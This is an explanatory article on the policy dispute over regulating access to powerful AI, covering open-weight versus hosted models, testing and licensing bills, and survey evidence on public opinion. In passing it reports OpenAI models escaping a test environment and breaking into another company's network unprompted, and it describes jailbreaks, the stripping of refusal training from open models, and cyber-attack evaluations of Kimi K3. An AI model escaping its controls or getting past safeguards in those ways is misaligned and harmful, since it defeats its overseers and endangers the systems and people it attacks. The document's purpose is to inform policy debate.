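# Competing demands for and against regulating access to powerful AI

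## What is being demanded, and of whom

The dispute over regulating access to powerful artificial intelligence (AI) is about who should be allowed to use the most capable models and what legal duties the companies that build them should have. Some people want to keep these models out of general circulation or bind their developers by law. Others want fewer rules because they expect rules to entrench a few large firms or give the state too much control. People on both sides worry about AI, so it is easy to mistake one demand for another.

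On 24 July 2026 Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories asked US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on models that anyone can download. Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI all signed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not, and some people accused it of wanting a ban on downloadable models to protect its business. Anthropic (2026) denied this three days later, saying that it had never asked for such a ban and that it wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, downloadable or not. The letter contains no position on mandatory tests, so much of the dispute was about a question that only Anthropic had raised.

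### Hosted models, open weights and what lies between

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which the developer sets by training. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Access means the practical ability to use a model, either through its developer's service or by running a copy.

A hosted model is one that users can reach only through a provider's service. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their strongest models this way. Because the provider keeps the model file, it can monitor use, limit or cut off a user, repair the safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests) and withdraw the model (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). A government can exert the same control by pressuring the provider. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two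 Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market, according to Forlini (2026) in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify, though its training data and code may stay private. One example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released for download in late July 2026. The developer cannot control copies that others have downloaded. If it later finds a serious flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that the public risk comes more from outsiders possessing the model than from their seeing it.

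These two arrangements are part of a longer range. Irene Solaiman, as summarised by Toh and Jain, describes a gradient of release: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud or programming interface, downloadable weights, and fully open. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows with several cases that developers differ even at the open end. Meta published the weights and architecture of its Llama 2 model, but neither the European Union nor the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, recognises it as open source. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights and training methods of its R1 model but not its training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, releases fully open models.

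The Open Source Initiative's test is whether people may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. It requires "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data rather than the full data, a compromise that remains in dispute. A single company can release models with different degrees of openness. OpenAI offers its best models only as hosted services, but in August 2025 it announced GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models. The OECD's *AI openness* treats that announcement as a reason for governments to look at the question of openness again.

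Some of a hosted model's ability can still pass to a rival who has never seen its weights, through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of American models, as Lawfare reported. Moonshot denied it, and GZERO Media found several researchers who doubted that the accusation was technically plausible. Distillation is also routine in the industry. The signatories of the July letter defended it as a normal technique but conceded that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* noted that one signatory, OpenAI, had itself accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms.

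### Testing and licensing

Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous capabilities before its developer offers it to the public. Developers may test voluntarily, be required to test, or be barred from releasing a model until it passes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company had worked "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The next month, Forlini reported that the administration was finishing a framework for such reviews that would be voluntary, at least on paper.

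Licensing goes further because the law forbids an activity unless an authority has given permission. Under a licensing bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and further approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

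A licensing requirement and a duty to test can both be called "safety regulation", but only licensing blocks a model's release when the authority does nothing. Under a duty to test, the developer tests, reports and releases unless someone intervenes. Anthropic's draft federal bill would impose a duty to test. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it, large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to outside evaluators, but the Commerce Department could stop a model only by going to a federal judge. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

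Some proposals fall between testing and licensing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes tests for every model and suggests that governments could make market entry conditional on passing them, which would make the tests function much like a licence.

### Two questions and four positions

Much of the confusion comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether the state should put enforceable duties on the companies that build AI. The second is whether capable models should be widely available. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the other, and real proposals exist for all four combinations of answers.

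In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose restrictions on developers and models. They would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", which they define as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. They would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models.

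The Just Security proposal would impose equally strict testing requirements on developers, with checks before and after deployment for cyberattack, bioweapon and loss-of-control risks. But any model that passed could enter the market, including Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic's July statement takes a similar position.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* leans against regulatory duties. It describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and proposes steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules, though it leaves room for "prudent" state laws. Smith and colleagues cite the plan as an example of a government treating openness as a strategic priority.

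The remaining combination is no binding duties for oneself and restrictions on somebody else's models. OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the US government is an example. In it, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed a "purely voluntary" federal partnership, with relief for participating companies from state laws on the security of frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence. Such relief is called preemption, in which a national law bars states from making or enforcing their own rules on the same matter. The submission also suggests that security requirements for data centres in the United States' trusted partner countries could include a ban on Chinese-produced models that violate users' privacy and create security risks.

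| | Keep capable models widely available | Restrict some or all capable models |
|---|---|---|
| **Bind developers by law** | Just Security, 2026: test every model, open or closed, and admit those that pass | Sanders and Casar, 2026: ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a regulator has rules |
| **Leave developers free of binding duties** | White House, 2025: avoid smothering AI in bureaucracy, and encourage open models | Lehane for OpenAI, 2025: a voluntary federal scheme and relief from state laws, with possible bans on certain Chinese models in partner countries' data centres |

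The table sorts statements, and those who made them have since changed position. OpenAI signed the July 2026 letter. The administration warned against bureaucracy in 2025, but a year later it was ordering a company to suspend models and considering whether to put Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, which would bar Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The rows also don't follow party lines. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a November survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds both Democrats and Republicans backing bills that would make a risk-management framework compulsory for frontier developers.

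The two questions are also less independent than the grid suggests. A legal restriction on a model always binds someone, so the bottom right cell is coherent only because the rule falls on someone else, here a Chinese developer or the operator of a data centre. A duty to test can also become a restriction, depending on the test. Toh and Jain would test whether a model's safeguards survive a deliberate attempt to train them away. If no open-weight model can pass, a law requiring that test will keep such models off the market even if it never mentions them. Anthropic wants testing to settle whether open models carry extra risk, rather than have lawmakers decide in advance, which is fair only if the people who design the test have not prejudged the question themselves.

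### Why deregulation and open access are different demands

A company may want deregulation, which reduces what developers must do, without wanting open access, which expands what everybody else can get. The OpenAI submission is an example. Lehane complained of 781 AI-related bills in the US states and argued that such laws were easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. He also warned against DeepSeek, whose models were "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He objected to the models' origin, and the same document calls the choice between open and closed AI a false one and favours making open models readily available to developers in partner countries. Still, he floated a ban that could have covered a competitor's free product, while proposing only optional duties for OpenAI.

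Senator Tom Cotton also distinguished between models by nationality. In July 2026 he urged the government to ban its agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, arguing that open weights may hide backdoors that an audit would miss. Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* first reported the letter, in which he also asked the administration to "actively nurture" open AI. The two requests are compatible, since someone can want more open models while opposing the use of Chinese ones already available.

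Demands for open release and for freedom from regulation often go together, for good reason. Writing in IEEE Spectrum (2024), the head of public policy at Stability AI, a developer of open models, argued that people who improve models "from dorm rooms and dining tables" could never comply with licensing rules designed for large laboratories. They can release their work openly only if such rules don't apply to them. A company with a legal department and a hosted product can comply, though it may prefer not to.

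Commercial interest explains some companies' positions. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so any additional model may increase demand for them, whereas companies that sell hosted models lose customers to free ones. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) concludes that how a company makes money can help predict where it stands. OpenAI and Google are exceptions, since both sell mostly closed models but signed the letter. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that dictates which models any company can offer. If she is right, OpenAI signed a letter about open access for reasons that have more to do with deregulation, though this has no bearing on whether the letter's arguments are sound.

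### The fears behind the demands

Five fears recur in these documents, and more than one camp holds each of them. The most familiar is misuse. Anthropic worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks and that open weights make this harder to prevent. The signatories of the Microsoft letter also worry about cyberattacks, and conclude that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

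Loss of control is the fear that AI systems will act against the wishes of the people who run them. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* refers to "machines humans cannot control". That fear came to seem less remote in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to. A letter from the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) cites the incident as a reason why the federal government cannot stay passive.

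That letter is equally concerned about state power. It calls the administration's handling of access to AI "ad hoc and unpredictable" and cites the June order to Anthropic as its example. More orderly proposals also raise this concern. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway. Anthropic is most worried about a different state, an authoritarian one with better models than the United States has.

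The demands differ most on corporate power. Sanders's office wants a ban and a regulator to stop "AI oligarchs". The signatories of the July letter, who include several of the world's largest companies, warn against leaving critical technology with "a few providers" and want open weights as the remedy.

Warnings about dependence on foreign AI differ by country. The Office of Sen. Tom Cotton's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026) presents American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models as the danger. The Hindustan Times, writing from India, warns instead against relying on a single supplier whose government can switch off another country's AI overnight, and it presents downloadable models as the protection.

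## How public concern becomes support for rules

People who fear AI can disagree about which laws they want. Someone who worries about misuse could want dangerous models tested, kept off the market, or left unregulated because governments misuse their powers too. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover most of the steps from worry to policy preference. At the last step, people's answers depend heavily on which alternative the pollster offers.

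### Perceived risk

More Americans expect AI to harm the country than to benefit it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on a nationally representative survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted in February and March 2026. Of these, 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years and 17% expected a positive effect. On regulation, 65% said the government had done too little and 8% said too much.

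Public concern and support for rules go together. Among people who expected a very negative effect, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 57% of those who expected as much good as bad. But 43% of the most optimistic group agreed, so worry can't fully explain this view.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average was 5.28. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity, after the researchers controlled for country, age, education, income and several attitudes. People who saw it as neither scored lowest. Respondents in China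 were the most optimistic about AI, but they also agreed most strongly that it requires regulation.

A worried person also has to decide whether the existing rules are good enough. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend on which others. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on respondents' political alignment and on whether they thought the European Union's planned AI law was adequate.

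In Annenberg's survey, 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. The parties differ much less on what the rules should be in future. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. The gap may be wider in Annenberg's survey because some Republicans who want standards hesitate to criticise a Republican administration's record.

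### Distrust of companies and of government

Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in either technology companies or government. Trust was related to who people thought should write the rules. People with confidence in their government leaned more towards government authority, while those with confidence in technology companies leaned less that way but still slightly preferred the government. The researchers had not planned these last comparisons, so the results are suggestive.

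Many Americans think the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry are mainly meant to benefit the companies. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% of the 1,690 adults surveyed by the polling firm Verasight in June chose this answer, while 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% said they didn't know enough to judge. The most common answer reflects a popular version of the worry about regulatory capture, the steering of rules towards the interests of the industry they govern. Respondents may have picked up this argument from the survey, because the answer included the explanation that companies would benefit by shaping rules in favour of those already established.

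In an earlier YouGov poll, conducted for the AI Policy Institute in September 2023, 68% of voters said that companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, while 31% attributed the calls to self-interest. Trust may have fallen by 2026, but the two polls are hard to compare. The 2023 figures leave almost nobody undecided or in between, while nearly half of respondents in 2026 chose an answer of that kind.

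Many people are also suspicious of the government. *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) reports a January poll of 1,000 Americans for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation. The poll found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and the same share were at least somewhat concerned about "the government regulating human-made expression that uses AI". But the second question was about speech. Someone who fears a law against mocking a senator with an AI-generated video may not object to safety tests for a model that could help design a weapon.

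Many voters also distrust the Trump administration to regulate AI. In the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), a December 2025 survey of 1,800 registered voters, 39% did not trust the administration at all to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, and 16% trusted it "not a lot", while 36% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount.

This distrust mostly hasn't turned people against regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 sample, 94% of Democrats disapproved of Donald Trump's performance as president, yet 70% of them wanted the government to review advanced models before release, compared with 62% of Republicans. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say if the government and an AI company disagree over safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the company, and 35% were unsure. Respondents may be thinking of the office rather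 than the person who holds it, or they may regard the companies as worse, but the published answers don't show which.

Many people also see oversight as partly the technology industry's job. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May and found that 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But slightly more assigned a great deal of responsibility for it to the technology industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%).

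People broadly agree that powerful AI should be monitored, but not on which institution they would trust to run it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organisation RAND. On a scale up to ten, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at six or higher, and 48% gave it a ten. Asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents chose "none of the above" more often than any other option, including the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership.

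Sargent and colleagues treat that answer as declining to give an opinion, but it could also mean the respondent considered the list and trusted none of the institutions on it. Of those who chose an institution, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, and people who cared more about monitoring were more likely to prefer the multinational one. However, the question was about who should run the systems, which is a different job from inspecting them.

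### What people prefer after hearing both sides

Critics of such polls can object that most respondents have never heard the case against regulation. To address this, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation designed a survey that gives respondents a briefing and then the strongest arguments on each side before asking for a decision. Experts from both sides review the arguments. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a round with 1,202 adults in July and August 2025.

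The survey covered AI that makes decisions about people's lives, for instance in hiring, banking or health care. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79% supported requiring such programs to pass a government test for bias, security weaknesses and likely breaches of the law before anyone could use them, and 78% wanted the government to be able to audit programs already in use.

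These percentages overlap, so at least 38% of respondents must have supported the tests while finding an argument against them convincing. A large part of the majority therefore accepted that regulation has drawbacks and still wanted it. Their support is firmer than agreement with a slogan, although the survey can't show how many people changed their minds because of the arguments, since every respondent saw them. The survey is also limited evidence of opinion about frontier models, because testing a hiring program for bias is very different from deciding whether the public may download a model that can find security flaws.

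Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on a different tradeoff. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question presented it as potentially giving up the American lead to China. Voters may still value that lead, since 72% of respondents in RAND's survey rated US leadership in AI at six or more out of ten.

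### A survey experiment in seven countries

People who are asked directly what matters to them can say that everything does. A conjoint experiment avoids this problem by having each person choose one proposal from each of several invented pairs, with the proposals' features varied at random. Because the features vary at random, researchers can measure how much each one affects the choice by comparing how often people pick proposals with it and without it.

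Lundgren and Tallberg included such an experiment in their December 2025 survey. The proposed regulations varied in three ways: whether they aimed to strengthen technological innovation or people's safety against AI harms, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set, they read a short text on the benefits and risks.

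Across all seven countries, people chose a proposal 12.5 percentage points more often when its purpose was safety than when its purpose was innovation. They chose it only 2.9 points more often when government authorities, rather than technology firms, would develop it. International rules had a similarly small advantage over national ones. Results differed widely between countries.

| Country | Advantage of safety over innovation (points) | Advantage of government over technology firms (points) |
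|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| India | 3.0 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) |
| China | 1.3 (not significant) | 10.5 |

The American figure for safety looks small beside the result from Fox News, whose respondents preferred protecting the public interest to promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. Part of the difference arises because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs, which pulls the average towards zero. By rough arithmetic, when the purposes differed, Americans chose the safety proposal about 65% of the time, a clear majority but still much smaller than 80%. The Fox News poll also asked about "the public interest", which is hard to oppose, and gave voters no other feature to weigh against it.

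Many more people in Verasight's survey suspected the industry's motives than trusted them, yet support for a proposal fell by less than three points in the experiment when technology firms wrote it. Suspicion of the companies may therefore do little to reduce support for an industry proposal if people like its purpose.

Both purposes in this experiment were purposes for regulation, so participants couldn't choose to have no rules. The results show what people want regulation to do, but not how many want less of it.

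### What the alternative does to the answer

For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked directly about less regulation. In June 2026, 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. Some pairs concerned advanced AI in general, and others concerned data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI.

| First option | Second option | First | Second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
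| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban on new local data centres | Data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban on new local data centres | Data centres with AI rules | 38% | 47% | 15% |

In this table, 63% of voters chose to ban more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation. When standards were on offer, 21% of the same voters chose practically the same ban, and most chose the standards. Campaigners could quote either figure as the level of support for a ban. The AI Policy Institute itself reads the 63% more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for prohibition, which seems right.

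The data-centre questions isolate the effect better because both used the same wording for the ban. Support for it fell from 57% to 38% when the competing option included rules for the AI systems inside the centres, such as safety requirements and help for workers. Some of the opposition to data centres therefore seems to be opposition to the lack of AI rules. The results differed again when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked only whether people supported new data centres in their area and offered a neutral answer. In that poll, 49% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 30% were neutral.

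The AI Policy Institute has said that it will advocate policies that impose guardrails and oversight on AI, so its survey questions deserve a close look. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives their exact wording. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that make the models would face no additional rules. The option for standards mentions preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control. The ban would be temporary, lasting until research has proved more powerful systems safe.

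According to the institute's report, the central questions included the counterargument. But the published wording of these three questions gives no argument for leaving AI unregulated, and does not mention innovation, cost or small developers. Voters had to choose between stopping bioweapons and letting companies avoid regulation, so the 78–8 result is probably about as high as support for standards can go.

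Support for oversight was lower on other, fairer questions in the same poll, but it still exceeded opposition. Government safety testing of AI models was favoured by 59% and opposed by 23% when the question included a warning that testing could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American development. Respondents preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, a useful result because the companies' own proposals often differ from their critics' on whether review should be required. Across the eight questions that the institute classes as about federal oversight, the side for oversight led by 36 to 70 points.

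Apparent support for preempting state laws can depend on how the answers are combined. Of the institute's respondents, 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 20% would let them set their own rules and 50% would let them regulate until Congress passes a law. The institute combines the last two groups and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. One could just as well combine the first and last groups and conclude that 66% would have the states give way once Congress acts, if not before. The 50% accept state laws for now and may well accept preemption later, but they seem to oppose removing state rules before there are federal rules to replace them. This fits with the Annenberg Public Policy Center's finding that 52% want the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead.

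### Opinion on open release

Most of these questions concern duties on developers. Pollsters have asked much less often whether people should be able to download powerful models. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* describes a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters from September 2023, in which 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models, 23% supported it, and about 30% took neither side.

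The institute had simplified the question because it doubted that most respondents would know what a model's "weights" were. That was sensible, but it leaves unclear what people thought they were opposing. Respondents who didn't know that anyone can modify a downloaded model, or that its developer can't recall it, had not really considered the main argument against releasing it. Respondents also missed much of the argument in favour if they didn't know that a small company or a university can run such a model without a large provider's permission. The poll is best read as a first impression, since it dates from 2023, before the release of DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3, the Chinese models at the centre of the recent dispute.

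None of the 35 questions in the institute's June 2026 poll is about open release. In the closest one, which offered a choice between two goals, 71% chose keeping powerful AI out of the hands of America's enemies to maintain a strategic advantage, and 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring the benefits of AI to the public. In a separate question, 64% supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with adversaries such as China and Russia.

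Opponents of open weights could count these voters as supporters, since a model that anyone can download is also available to an adversary. But Senator Cotton, who favours open American models but not Chinese ones in government, could have given the majority answer to both questions without contradicting himself. American export limits also can't keep China from having models made by Chinese companies.

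Verasight asked a question closer to the issue of access, and 80% of respondents said the federal government should have authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. But respondents could assume the danger was established. In the dispute over open models, people disagree about whether a given model is dangerous enough to withhold and who should decide. A voter could support the blocking power and still want nearly every open model released.

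### How firm these opinions are

Several of the polls come from organisations with a cause, and each found support for it. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates oversight, found support for oversight among voters. FIRE, which defends free speech, found that 92% of respondents think it at least somewhat important that governments protect free speech when they regulate AI. Both results may be accurate, and they are compatible. Annenberg Public Policy Center and Fox News, which have no comparable cause, also found large majorities for more regulation, so the sponsors probably did not create the overall support for it. They had more influence over which worry respondents had in mind when they answered.

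The polls also differ in how they recruited respondents. The AI Policy Institute and the Program for Public Consultation used opt-in online panels from the same supplier, Cint, though the Program for Public Consultation used other suppliers too. Weighting can correct for age or education, but not fully for whatever makes people sign up to answer surveys. Fox News drew its respondents at random from a national voter file, so its similar result provides independent support.

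A harder problem is that many respondents may have had no opinion until somebody asked for one. The seven-country experiment offers good evidence of this. Lundgren and Tallberg report that people chose whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time. Being shown first rather than second raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by almost 12 percentage points, nearly as much as a promise of safety did. The researchers varied the features evenly across positions, so the order effect doesn't distort their estimates, but people with strong convictions would not be swayed so much by the order.

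The preference for government authority looks especially weak. Compared with when a set of questions came first, it was 4.0 points stronger when the set came second and 2.9 points stronger when it came third. Since the average over all positions was only 2.9 points, respondents must have started with almost no such preference, and they seem to have developed one during the survey. The preference for safety did not change significantly with the order of the questions. About 39% of the sample failed an attention check, but the main results held among those who passed.

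A poll that doesn't offer a "not sure" option can also hide how many people are undecided. In Verasight's poll, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 11% opposed it, leaving nobody unsure. When the AI Policy Institute asked about mandatory safety tests before release and offered "not sure" as an answer, 71% were in favour, 13% against and 16% unsure. The questions differed in other ways, and the institute's included an opposing argument, but some of Verasight's 89% would probably have chosen "not sure" if offered it.

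General support for oversight has been fairly stable where researchers have asked about it twice. The Program for Public Consultation found 81% in favour of tests for decision-making AI in March 2024 and 79% in the summer of 2025. The figures would probably have moved more if people were answering at random or reacting to that month's news. Many people seem to have a settled feeling that somebody should check these systems, but few settled views on who should do it or with what powers.

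It is unclear how much the public cares about regulating AI, because respondents can call it urgent without giving anything up. Fox News's 77% doesn't show how many would rank it above the cost of living or change their vote over it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, which is a prediction about politics rather than a statement of their own priorities. Verasight surveyed people in June 2026, the month the administration forced two Anthropic models off the market. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

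Party loyalty does not yet determine how people view AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump, and 24% expected no difference on AI regulation, the largest such share for any of the eight. The researchers suggest that the issue is new and that the parties have no established positions on it. Once the parties take sides, some voters will probably follow them, and the small partisan gaps of 2026 may widen.

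## Why openly released models prompt calls for restriction

The main argument for restricting open-weight models is that nobody can undo a release. A company that hosts a model can switch it off if it proves more dangerous than expected. Once the company has published the weights, it can only ask people to stop using the copies they have downloaded.

### What the developer gives up

Providers can act against misuse of a hosted model, for example by monitoring requests or withdrawing the model, because they control access to it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose these options when they publish a model's weights, because people can copy the files, share them and run them on unmonitored private machines.

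Wrongly releasing a model is therefore harder to correct than wrongly withholding one. A developer that withholds a harmless model can still publish it later, losing only the good it would have done in the meantime, but a developer that publishes a dangerous model can't recall it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical comparison of release policies, represents this as a one-time loss applied to every open release. It also allows for one-time losses when access is controlled, for instance if someone breaks into the provider or if one failure cuts off all its customers at once. Theft complicates the case for hosting, since a developer can't recall a stolen model file either.

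### Removing the safeguards

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is one protection that stays with a published model, because it is part of the weights. But anyone with the weights can change them, and AISI considers a published model's refusal training "often easily reversible."

*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (Irish Times, 2026), which carries a Financial Times report from May, gives examples of what altered models produce. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with its protections removed responded to a question about spreading chlorine gas through a crowded indoor space. It also generated code for stealing credit card information and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

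If a modified model answers a question, the answer may still be wrong or easy to find elsewhere. Similarly, Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that in July 2026 the security testing company Mindgard got two of Moonshot's Kimi models to discuss biological weapons and assassinations, but Mindgard didn't establish whether the information would work. Moonshot said it was reviewing the findings and welcomed outside testing.

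Mindgard used a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions without altering its weights. Jailbreaks also work on hosted models, but a provider that learns of one can try to block it for all its users at once. People who have downloaded a model can keep the version the jailbreak works on.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. The safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but appeared to resist jailbreaks better than those of other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI cautions that users who run their own copy of the model can get around them. Removable safeguards may still have some value. Commey distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, who will remove them, from opportunists, some of whom won't bother.

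### Marginal risk

Marginal risk, an idea from a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, is the harm a model's release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If an altered model gives someone only what they could have found in a library, its release has added little harm. In Commey's summary, Kapoor and colleagues argue that one must compare an open model with its substitutes, and that its benefits and harms both come from easy customisation and weak monitoring.

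The test has four steps. The first is to identify a specific threat, including who would do what and how the model would help. The second is to ask what that person could already achieve with other models, search engines or ordinary software. The third is to consider existing defences, which limit the damage whether or not the attacker has the new model. The last is to estimate the added harm, meaning the extra damage or extra attackers that remain after accounting for those alternatives and defences.

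An attacker with a foothold in a small company's network might use an AI model to do the rest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of a similar threat. The two institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which they estimate would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

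How much Kimi K3 adds to the tools an attacker already has depends on the attacker. The evaluators had disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, which are switched on for the public. An attacker stopped by those safeguards would otherwise have to use something like GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model before Kimi K3 and reached step 11. Kimi K3 gets that attacker six steps further and occasionally succeeds completely. It adds little for someone who can already get past an American provider's safeguards, apart from freedom from monitoring and perhaps a lower price.

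The simulated network had almost no defences. Nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone directs it and gives it initial access. Its chances of success against a well-defended network are unknown.

Kimi K3 adds much less on harder work. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker take over the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

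Independent testers at Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 sustained long attacks far more reliably than GLM-5.2 but produced no verified solution on a harder set of challenges. The added harm therefore seems to fall mainly on poorly protected organisations, which are also the least likely to be preparing for it.

Before OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, its researchers examined the risk that someone would retrain the model to help create a biological weapon. They did the retraining themselves to see how capable a misuser could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*). They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cyber risk, they trained it on contests in which players break into practice systems.

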